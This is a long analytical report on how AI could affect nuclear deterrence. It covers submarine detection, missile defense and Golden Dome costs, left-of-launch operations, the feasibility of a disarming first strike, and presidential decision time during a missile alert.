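Predictions of a transparent ocean are older than the current wave of AI. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported former US submarine officer Bryan Clark's argument that new sensors and big-data computing were making submarines much easier to detect. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study, made the best-known prediction, that the oceans would probably become transparent in most circumstances by the 2050s.

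Clark seems to have qualified this position in a later article, writing that new sonar alone won't make the oceans transparent, partly because US submarines are still the world's quietest.

Horowitz, drawing partly on a 2019 article by the submarine warfare scholar Owen Coté, argues that drones are too small, have too little power, and have too much trouble communicating underwater to follow missile submarines in real time. Even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, Horowitz thinks watching the exits would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI.

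Stefanick's forecast covers roughly the next 20 years, while the Australian study is about the 2050s, so both could be right. They also differ on whether someone will discover a submarine signal that carries much farther than the known ones. Stefanick treats AI mainly as software for interpreting sensor data, but a better sensor invented with AI's help could undermine the forecast more than faster processing would. Stefanick urges the United States to keep testing new ideas for sensors so that it doesn't miss one.

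Even then, an ocean-wide network would be visible long before it was finished, giving the other side time to prepare jammers and decoys. AI can help with deception at sea, as it can on land, though a decoy may only need to play a recording of a real submarine. Russia's Surrogat, a drone designed to imitate a submarine, has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometers.

### Why some fleets are more exposed

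The United States has 14 missile submarines and direct access to two oceans. China has six, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*. Britain has four and normally keeps at least one on patrol. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of tracking any one submarine, and the attempts are independent, its chance of tracking all the submarines at sea falls from 20 percent when there is one to about 0.03 percent when there are five.

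Noise and geography make China's problem worse. Defense News' *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network* (2025) quotes officers who wrote in a Chinese military journal that the chance of an enemy discovering Chinese submarines as they leave port is "extremely high". The officers may have exaggerated to win funding, but Clark told the outlet that their overall assessment was realistic. Their assessment covers China's submarines in general. Stefanick quotes a retired US naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that China's missile submarines weren't loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

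Russia and China partly make up for these weaknesses by keeping missile submarines in bastions, areas close to home that they protect with aircraft, mines, seabed sensors and attack submarines. A hunter in a bastion is also being hunted. Suppose it would take 63 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender would take 20 days on average to find the hunter. The chance that the defender succeeds first is then

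(1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/63) ≈ 76%

If more sensors or better software cut the defender's time to 10 days, the chance rises to 86 percent. Stefanick expects AI to help the defender more, because fixed sensors in familiar water can collect training data all year and the defender knows where its own vessels are.

Chinese experts disagree about how much AI will help track submarines. Some cited in China Brief think cheap drones could watch narrow passages, then follow missile submarines and keep them out of certain areas. Others doubt that any country could deploy enough drones to cover the sea. One scholar in Beijing said researchers were studying the question because China's missile submarines are fewer and worse than those of other nuclear powers.

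China is developing a network called Transparent Ocean, which would use AI to link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe an August 2025 drill in which Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and tracks in real time. They call it an early demonstration of the automated system China wants. Horowitz is more cautious, testifying that the network is still at the research and prototype stage.

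Such a network would probably protect China's own missile submarines before it threatened American ones. *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (Brookes, 2026), by the US Navy's intelligence chief, lists protecting missile submarines among the purposes of Chinese undersea warfare. Sensors in the South China Sea could expose US attack submarines hunting Chinese missile submarines there, but most of the ocean where US missile submarines can hide is thousands of kilometers away.

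## Can faster missile defense absorb a weakened retaliation?

The 44 interceptors that defend the United States could probably stop five simple warheads, if their test record holds up in war and their failures are unrelated. They would almost certainly let at least one through if the warheads arrived among good decoys. AI could help the defense tell warheads from decoys and waste fewer interceptors. It could also speed up the decision to fire at a missile that is still climbing, but that phase is so short that a person would hardly have time to approve the shot.

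### The three phases of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases.

| Phase | Length | What happens | Where faster software could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes, or slightly less for some solid-fuel missiles | The engines burn and the missile climbs | Recognizing the launch and predicting the missile's path |
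| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | The warhead coasts through space with decoys and debris | Picking out the warhead, assigning interceptors and checking for hits |
| Terminal | Under 1 minute | The warhead falls through the atmosphere | Assigning the last interceptors within reach |

Satellites and radars already report a launch within about a minute. The hardest problem is discrimination, or telling the warhead from everything that travels with it. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons beside it.

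American interceptors carry a kill vehicle that destroys the target by steering into it. Its sensor first detects the objects about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. AI could combine the sensor's data with radar data and look for small differences in temperature or spin between the objects. The Missile Defense Agency plans to launch two prototype satellites in 2029 to help distinguish warheads from decoys, according to testimony by its director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026).

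The software would have to learn these differences from tests and simulations, but the Pentagon's test office warns in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* that opponents develop new threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops test targets and detailed models of them. If an attacker makes the balloons look and move alike, the sensors may record no difference for the software to find.

Air resistance removes light decoys in the terminal phase, but by then only interceptors near the target can reach the warhead. This partly explains why Israel's successes in missile defense don't carry over to ICBMs. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that Israeli and US defenses stopped 60 to 80 percent of the medium-range missiles in one Iranian attack. Those missiles flew at about 3 kilometers per second, while ICBM warheads fly at more than 7 kilometers per second. Letting 20 to 40 percent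 of missiles through is also tolerable only when their warheads are conventional.

### Why the boost phase leaves little room for approval

Hitting a missile while its engines burn avoids most of the decoy problem, because the missile usually hasn't released its warheads or decoys yet. But the interceptor must be based nearby, and it can't launch until the defense knows roughly where the missile is going.

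For North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18, the American Physical Society assumes that sensors detect the missile 30 seconds after launch and that computers calculate an intercept course within 45 seconds of launch. An interceptor in orbit would have to hit the missile by about 165 seconds after launch, which leaves it 120 seconds to fly. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, 90 seconds remain.

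Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so the defense needs enough of them to have one in range at any moment. The study's estimates show what a 30-second decision costs:

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
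| 10 solid-fuel Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Against the Hwasong-18, the pause takes a quarter of the flight time but more than doubles the number of interceptors needed. This is partly because the area an interceptor can reach, like the area a fleeing launcher can reach, grows with the square of the distance it can travel. An interceptor also spends its first seconds accelerating, so the pause cuts time from the part of the flight when it would be moving fastest.

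The study says machine learning might speed up the prediction of the missile's path and the decision to fire, but gives no figure. If it cut the time between detection and a firing solution from 15 seconds to five, the constellation needed against a Hwasong-18 would shrink by about a fifth, based on the scaling in the table. Alternatively, the constellation could stay the same size and an officer could use the ten seconds to think.

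Interceptors on ships and drones do no better. After a 30-second pause, even a fast interceptor fired from a safe position off North Korea's coast could not catch a Hwasong-18 launched from the north-central part of the country.

Russian missiles would be even harder to intercept. In a 2026 talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, calculates that an ICBM from the nearest Russian base could boost for only 150 seconds and still reach Seattle. Lamb warns that the automation such a defense needs would raise the risk of firing by mistake, and a false alarm over North Korea could send dozens of interceptors over China.

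Leaders could keep some control by deciding in advance when to switch on automatic firing, as operators do with Patriot and Aegis. But they would then be approving interceptions before any missile had been launched, probably during a crisis.

### The interceptors the United States has now

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from ICBMs. As of February 2025, it had 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. The Pentagon expected the first of 21 newer interceptors in about 2028, so the total is probably still 44.

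Interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, according to the American Physical Society. The test conditions were favorable. Only two tests used targets with ICBM range, sunlight lit the target in every successful test, and no test involved several attacking missiles at once.

The most recent live intercept on public record seems to be one Janes reported in December 2023, when an interceptor from California hit an intermediate-range target launched from a cargo plane. The only intercept on DOT&E's list for fiscal 2025 was a simulated one in June 2025. The office says the system can stop "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures.

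### How many warheads 44 interceptors can stop

If each shot has a 55 percent chance of success and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%

A defense that fires four interceptors at each warhead can engage 11 warheads with 44 interceptors. Its chance of stopping all 11 is only about 63 percent, because each warhead has a 4 percent chance of getting through.

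Faster software could help the defense use fewer interceptors by giving it time to fire two, check the result, and fire two more only if both missed. This gives the same 96 percent chance of destroying a warhead as firing all four at once, but uses an average of 2.4 interceptors per warhead, so 44 would cover about 18 warheads. However, the US military has never tested the system this way, and the American Physical Society doubts that its sensors could reliably confirm a kill.

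Now suppose a first strike leaves five warheads, and each arrives with or without ten convincing decoys.

| Situation | Chance of stopping all five warheads |
|---|---|
| No decoys, four independent shots at each warhead | 81% |
| No decoys, but a shared flaw makes all shots hit or miss together | 55% |
| Ten decoys per warhead, and the defense can't tell them apart | 1.6% |
| Ten decoys per warhead; software rejects 90% of decoys and no warheads | 81% |
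| Ten decoys per warhead; software rejects 90% of decoys and 10% of warheads | 48% |

In the third row, the defense has 44 interceptors for 55 objects, so even if it fires only one at each, it must leave 11 alone. Software that rejects nine decoys in ten cuts the number of objects to ten and restores the original odds. But the software must almost never reject a warhead, because the defense won't fire at anything it rejects.

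The second row shows that interceptors can share a weakness, just as launchers can. If a design flaw makes them miss, or they all home in on the same decoy, firing four is no better than firing one.

An attacker could also interfere with the radars by detonating a nuclear weapon in space. The American Physical Society calculates that a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and radars would have trouble tracking anything behind it.

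### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger national missile defense system in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. The Pentagon hasn't published the system's design, but the plan calls for sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space, including interceptors that would hit missiles during their boost phase.

AI would mostly work in the network that connects these parts. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has called command and control the program's "secret sauce", and nine companies are guiding its development. Collins told Congress that the Missile Defense Agency is using AI to allocate weapons, which matters most in large raids that come in several waves. Good allocation keeps two batteries from firing at the same missile while another gets through, but it can't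 provide more interceptors once the supply runs out.

The first large tests, one of them in June 2026, checked software and new links between sensors and weapons. Officials called them promising but released few results. Also in June, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced that a directed-energy system had detected, targeted and destroyed drones and cruise missiles on its own (OKDiario, *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield*). Drones and cruise missiles are much easier to stop than ICBM warheads.

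Golden Dome's orbital interceptors are scheduled for later than President Trump promised. He said the shield would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the first prototype flights in 2027, a final test against a missile in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030. Twelve companies share $3.2 billion for prototypes. Funding was also uncertain as of August 2026, because most of the program's 2027 money depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

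The administration puts the cost of the national missile defense system the president ordered at about $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would meet the order. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the administration's seems to cover a shorter period and may leave out some weapons.

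Interceptors in space account for about 60 percent of the higher estimate. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the budget office assumed 7,800 of them, enough to engage ten missiles at once. Each would last about five years before falling out of orbit, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take about 30,000. Launches make up less than 5 percent of this layer's cost, so cheaper satellites would reduce it far more than cheaper rockets would. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of building satellites.

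The budget office says that even at that price, the shield couldn't stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. Its design would let each layer keep operating if it lost contact with national command. That makes the shield harder to disable, but it also means local crews or software would decide when to fire.

### Why a rival sees part of an attack

The same 44 interceptors are far more useful to a state that strikes first. If a rival fired all 100 of its launchers, each carrying one warhead and no decoys, the interceptors would stop about 24 warheads and 76 would land.

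Now suppose the state with the shield strikes first, with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher. Firing four interceptors at each of the five or so surviving warheads raises the chance that none lands from 0.6 percent to about 81 percent. Without a shield, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance of destroying each launcher to get the same result.

The United States may sincerely intend its missile defenses for North Korea, but a Chinese planner has to consider whether they could stop the missiles China had left after a US first strike. Besides the 44 American interceptors in silos, ship-based interceptors might also be used. In November 2020, a US Navy ship destroyed an ICBM-range target with an SM-3 IIA, an interceptor built for shorter-range missiles, although the test conditions were very favorable. The American Physical Society notes that the Navy's 60 planned missile-defense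 ships could carry scores to hundreds of these interceptors. Together with those in silos, they would far outnumber the Chinese missiles expected to survive a US first strike.

The calculation reverses if the survivors carry good decoys, as the 1.6 percent case showed. A rival that trusted its decoys could worry less about the shield. But it has to judge how well American software will tell warheads from decoys many years from now, and it can't inspect that software, so secret progress in AI could frighten it as much as new silos it can see.

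### The case for a limited shield

Supporters argue that limited defenses make nuclear war less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says they strengthen deterrence and give leaders time and options in a crisis. The argument is strongest for attacks of one or two missiles. If a rogue officer launched a single missile without decoys, four interceptors might well stop it, and the president wouldn't have to decide whether to retaliate for the loss of a city. A state planning a small nuclear strike as a warning would have to fire more missiles to be sure that one got through, which makes the threat riskier to carry out.

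None of this requires a shield that could stop Russia's arsenal, but it is hard to convince rivals that a limited shield will stay limited. US law used to call for defense against a "limited" attack, but Congress deleted that word in 2016. New weapons take a decade or more to build, so Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for the shield the US might have in 20 years.

The obvious reply for a state facing a missile shield is to add warheads or weapons that avoid it. The American Physical Society estimates that one more ICBM costs about $20 million, and that matching it with interceptors in space could cost roughly 1,000 times as much. The United States and Russia also no longer face legal limits on such a buildup, since New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House notes.

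A limited shield therefore seems justified as a defense against an accidental launch or a small North Korean attack, but the case for it as a way to calm relations with China seems weak. According to the physicists' study, a shield against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals react as soon as work on it begins.

### Stopping missiles before launch

"Left of launch" operations are attempts to disable missiles before launch, using methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The name comes from timelines that run from left to right, where events before launch appear to its left. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo in which the US Army and Navy sought a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defense.

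A 2019 US policy review counted attacks on launchers, along with interceptors, as a form of missile defense. Laura Grego, a physicist who later co-chaired the American Physical Society study, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability. Guetlein has since said that Golden Dome will include "left of launch counterattacks", and Russia and China have condemned the idea in a joint statement.

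Grego's objection is hard to answer when the missiles are nuclear. Bombing them before launch is a counterforce strike, even if the attacker expects them to be fired within the hour. A cyberattack isn't necessarily milder, because exploiting one hidden flaw could disable every missile of the same type. The attacker couldn't be sure it would work, because a routine software update might have removed the flaw.

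AI could help find such flaws and spot preparations for a launch. According to The New Republic, software from the company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 78 percent were right. Those predictions covered many kinds of events, so the overall accuracy rate shows little about how well the software could predict a nuclear launch.

False alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for mobile launchers. Suppose a state prepares a real attack on one day in 1,000, and software catches 99 percent of real preparations but raises an alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. It would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. A leader who acted on a false alarm could start a nuclear war with a state that had no plan to fire.

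## Could an AI lead make a disarming first strike possible?

A large AI lead could make a disarming first strike much easier to prepare, but probably not reliable enough to risk against Russia or China. The danger would be greatest if one state's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt their nuclear forces. Rivals may fear such a strike and act on that fear years before anyone could carry it out.

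### The case that AI makes the hardware affordable

In June 2026, Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, set out the strongest case that an AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. The argument is more about money than reaction speed. An attacker would have to prevent launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos and intercept whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the military tasks are all physically possible, but that doing them on the necessary scale has always cost too much.

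Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state well ahead in AI could then afford more surveillance satellites, precise missiles and interceptors than its rivals could match. More precise missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a first strike would then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

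The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a missile with the cost of building one. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender spends $10 to offset each dollar its rival spends on missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender spends ten cents per dollar. The rival can then no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles, because each one costs less to stop than to build.

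Pimpale bases the expected savings partly on the accounts of two US launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this is desk work that AI might take over. Such work also makes some parts expensive. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, mostly because of design and testing, even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

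These accounts support a large saving, but a smaller one than in the example. Production and launch operations make up the other 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI did all the research, sales and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production and operations costs by 68 to 80 percent. Going from $10 million to $100,000 would require cutting them by 97 to 98 percent.

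Mass production might supply some of the difference. In a longer essay, Pimpale derives the $100,000 figure from Brilliant Pebbles, a US plan for orbital interceptors that was dropped in 1993. A 1988 estimate for the plan is equivalent to roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. Pimpale guesses that AI and a production run of 100,000 would reduce this to between $50,000 and $200,000. Ground-based interceptors would still cost about $3 million each, not counting their silos.

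The essay estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half of it for launches, assuming launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram. At the current price of about $1,600, launches alone would cost $160 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a US national shield works out to about $24 million per orbital interceptor over 20 years. AI would have to cut that more than a hundredfold to reach Pimpale's figure of $200,000, which includes launch.

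### Would the rival's costs stay the same?

Pimpale's example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile and that the rival's missiles never get cheaper. The table changes these assumptions one at a time and leaves out launch costs.

| Case | Price of an interceptor | Interceptors needed per extra missile | Price of a missile | Shield's cost per $1 spent on missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
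| Pimpale's example before AI | $10 million | 1 | $1 million | $10 |
| Pimpale's example with an AI lead | $100,000 | 1 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| AI lead, four shots at each missile | $100,000 | 4 | $1 million | $0.40 |
| AI lead, four shots, and the rival's missiles are also ten times cheaper | $100,000 | 4 | $100,000 | $4 |
| AI lead, one shot at each object, and each missile carries ten cheap, convincing decoys | $100,000 | 11 | $1 million | $1.10 |
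| AI lead, interceptors in orbit, solid-fuel missiles fired together from one area | $100,000 | 1,600 | $1 million | $160 |

The last row uses the American Physical Society's estimate that defending against each additional Hwasong-18 fired from the same area would take 1,600 more interceptors in orbit. Even if a missile costs $20 million, as the physicists estimate, the shield costs $8 for every dollar spent on missiles.

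A first strike changes this result because it would destroy most of the rival's missiles before launch. If it destroys 95 percent of them, the rival must buy 20 missiles for one more to survive. At $20 million each, those missiles cost $400 million, while the extra interceptors cost $160 million, so the shield's cost falls to 40 cents for each dollar the rival spends. This excludes what the attacker spends to destroy the other 19 missiles. Pimpale's reversal is therefore possible for a state that strikes first, but only if the strike itself is very effective.

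Whether the rival's own costs would stay fixed depends on the rival. China, for example, has a strong AI industry, and Pimpale's essay puts the US lead at only about seven months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that there may be no single step in AI big enough to let a country dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. They also expect a larger lead to be hard to build, because governments can steal AI models or sabotage their development. Pimpale thinks a lead could still grow once AI speeds up its own development and states guard their research more closely.

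The assumption fits Russia better, since it has no significant AI industry. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't undermine China's deterrent, but that Russia might eventually fall too far behind economically to keep up. It describes the smaller nuclear powers as the most exposed, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

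Even a rival without advanced AI could still build decoys and more missiles of a known design.

### Everything has to work the first time

In an interview with 80,000 Hours three months before Pimpale's article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made the main argument against such a strike being possible. They accepted that AI could help with every part of it. But they said the attacker would have to disable or destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, and couldn't rehearse the whole attack against the real targets. Lalwani doubted that a president would fully trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

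The strike can be divided into four tasks: preventing launch on warning, dealing with the submarines, dealing with the mobile launchers and destroying the silos. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all four is the product of their individual chances, so confidence falls quickly. The same is true of the steps in destroying a single launcher. The last two columns add a missile shield that has a 50 or 90 percent chance of stopping all the surviving warheads.

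| Chance that each task succeeds | No retaliation lands, without a shield | With a 50% shield | With a 90% shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 95% | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 99.75% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Without a missile shield, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each task still has about a one-in-three chance of suffering retaliation. Adding a shield with a 90 percent chance of stopping retaliation reduces that to about 3 percent, slightly better than raising the chance of success at every task to 99 percent without a shield. To be 99 percent sure of avoiding retaliation, the attacker needs a 99.75 percent chance of success at each task without the shield, but only about 97.4 percent with it. Pimpale's essay therefore treats missile defense as essential to the plan.

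However, a shield's success rate depends on how many warheads survive the first strike. Winter-Levy said a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, which would overwhelm a shield built to stop a handful. If the 90 percent shield always fails against a submarine that the first strike missed, but works as before against other surviving forces, the 97 percent in the top row drops to 88 percent.

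The tasks also affect each other. If the rival learned of the plan, it could make every task harder by sending out its launchers and submarines and putting its silo crews on alert. A successful attack on its command system would make every task easier. If all four tasks always succeeded or failed together, the top-left figure would be 90 percent instead of 66 percent. But the attacker could not reliably find out how closely the tasks were linked.

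How much confidence is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would justify a first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the strike's other costs. If I is ignored, a strike with a 66 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain is at least about half of D. At 96 percent the gain must be at least about 4 percent of D, and at 99 percent about 1 percent. If retaliation would kill ten million people, a strike with a 99 percent chance of success would still lead to an average of 100,000 deaths on the attacker's side. The formula assumes that a state that doesn't strike stays at peace.

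### Simple weapons and backup command systems

AI might not have to find every weapon if it could prevent them from being fired. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a lead in superhuman AI would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He imagined sensors finding the weapons and swarms of tiny drones disabling them.

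Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that an AI lead would make a disarming first strike easy, partly because nuclear weapons are so simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers. Missiles use microprocessors for guidance, but could work with much older technology. The weapons aren't connected to a network, so an attacker can't hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib think the systems that transmit launch orders could be more vulnerable.

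Those systems have many backups. Lalwani said the US nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. They use different frequencies and software, and some may not be digital. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of cutting each of five independent links, there would still be a 41 percent chance that at least one survived.

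That protection largely disappears if the links share a software flaw. AI is already good at finding such flaws, and Winter-Levy considered cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command. An attacker would probably still need to stay inside the rival's networks undetected for a long time. It also couldn't test its software on the real system without risking discovery, and a copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret network. The defender can also use AI to find and fix the same flaws.

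Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a launch-on-warning system outright. A cyberattack might instead delay the response or make leaders doubt their warnings. Delaying retaliation by a few minutes could help the attacker, but the cyberattack could also backfire, because a leader who discovers an intruder in the nuclear command system may conclude that an attack has begun.

Killing a rival's leaders has similar limits. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that this might delay decisions by minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons. But some states have prepared for losing their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

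The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy said it was designed to trigger retaliation automatically, but according to Pimpale's essay, it only gave officers in a bunker the authority to launch, and they would then decide whether to do so.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that states that lost confidence in these arrangements might give more people the authority to launch, or build systems that fire unless someone regularly signals them not to. A desperate state could even threaten to damage the world's climate by detonating a large hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile shield could prevent. All of these measures would make a first strike harder, but they would also make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely.

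### Testing, factories and launches

AI may be able to do much of the design work before Pimpale's mid-2030s date. The longer essay reports that AI in 2026 completes one-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, and forecasts that it will handle tasks of several days by the early 2030s. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March.

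AI is still much weaker at open-ended invention. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, reported on two models that had tried to match a recent human advance in AI training. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Both sets of results also come from software research, where experiments can run on a computer, so they may not carry over to developing an interceptor that has to hit a target in space.

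Pimpale acknowledges that physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up development. Manufacturing is another limit, because making hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors takes know-how that factory workers learn on the job and rarely write down. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a usable first strike, and three to five years to build the missile defense.

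Launches would also take time, and rivals would see them. Launching 100,000 interceptors of about a tonne each would take about 1,000 flights by a rocket that carried 100 tonnes, or almost one a day for three years. If the interceptors lasted five years, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes for its design, replacing them would take another 200 launches a year.

Rivals might still respond too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next US missile submarine, began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. In those 11 years, a state could complete two or three of the building programs Pimpale describes. A rival that needed new submarines would struggle to build them in time, but one that needed more decoys or trucks could respond much sooner.

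Winter-Levy focuses on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, which would open a window of vulnerability. Better software for analyzing intelligence might open one with little warning, because a state could run it on data it already collects, without launching new satellites. The state would still have to test the software and adapt its plans, and it would still lack a defense against retaliation. A sharp improvement in finding targets therefore looks possible by the mid-2030s, but the complete set of weapons Pimpale describes would probably take longer.

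### Is a rival's fear enough?

A state might benefit from a first-strike capability without using it. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals could credibly threaten to win almost any war, and that a rival that saw no chance of surviving might give in without a fight. But the leading state would have to reveal enough about its capability to make the threat convincing, which would help the rival find countermeasures.

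History offers little evidence that military superiority alone can force a nuclear-armed state to surrender something vital. Pimpale's essay describes a secret 1983 US study, which found that under generous assumptions a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, yet the Soviet Union did not capitulate. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but still can't make it give up what it values most. The United States also didn't attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons when no other country had them, so a rival may doubt that a state would use even a working first-strike capability.

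Threats can work better when the target has less at stake. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state far ahead in AI could win more wars in third countries even if every nuclear deterrent remained intact, because its rivals wouldn't risk their own cities over those countries.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to what they believe about a nuclear system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When an automated system controlled the strike, the public were over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defense.

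The effect was moderate, and many participants didn't change their minds. Schwartz and Horowitz still warn that a state could bluff, since uncertainty about whether such a system exists might be enough to make an opponent back down. The survey tested a threat to retaliate automatically, not a threat to disarm an opponent. A state that is behind in AI could also threaten automatic retaliation, which might cancel some of the leader's advantage.

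Fear can also lead a rival to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that states might risk nuclear escalation to keep an opponent from gaining an AI advantage that threatened their survival. To take that risk, a rival only has to believe that the capability is coming. To be coerced, it must also believe that a disarming strike would work, that the leading state would carry it out, and that giving in would be safer than resisting.

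A leading state with no plans for a first strike would struggle to prove it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. Inspectors could check for known threats such as advanced missile defenses, but ruling out unforeseen ones would eventually require monitoring the country's entire research system.

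## Does AI give leaders more time to judge a warning, or less?

AI could give leaders a few extra minutes to judge a warning of long-range missiles, mostly by speeding up the work between the first satellite detection and the president's briefing. A rival can take away more time than AI adds by firing from submarines close to shore. The extra minutes also help little if every report a president sees has passed through the same software, because a single error could then look like independent confirmation from several sources.

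### A missile alert, minute by minute

Decision time is the minutes leaders have between a credible warning and the last moment they can act on it. Nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) describes how an alert would run if the president wanted to fire US land-based missiles before Russian warheads reached them.

| Minutes after Russia launches | What happens |
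|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
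| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with codes, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

On this schedule, the president has about seven minutes to decide. The radars, the first sensors of a different kind to check the satellite data, may not report until two minutes before the deadline.

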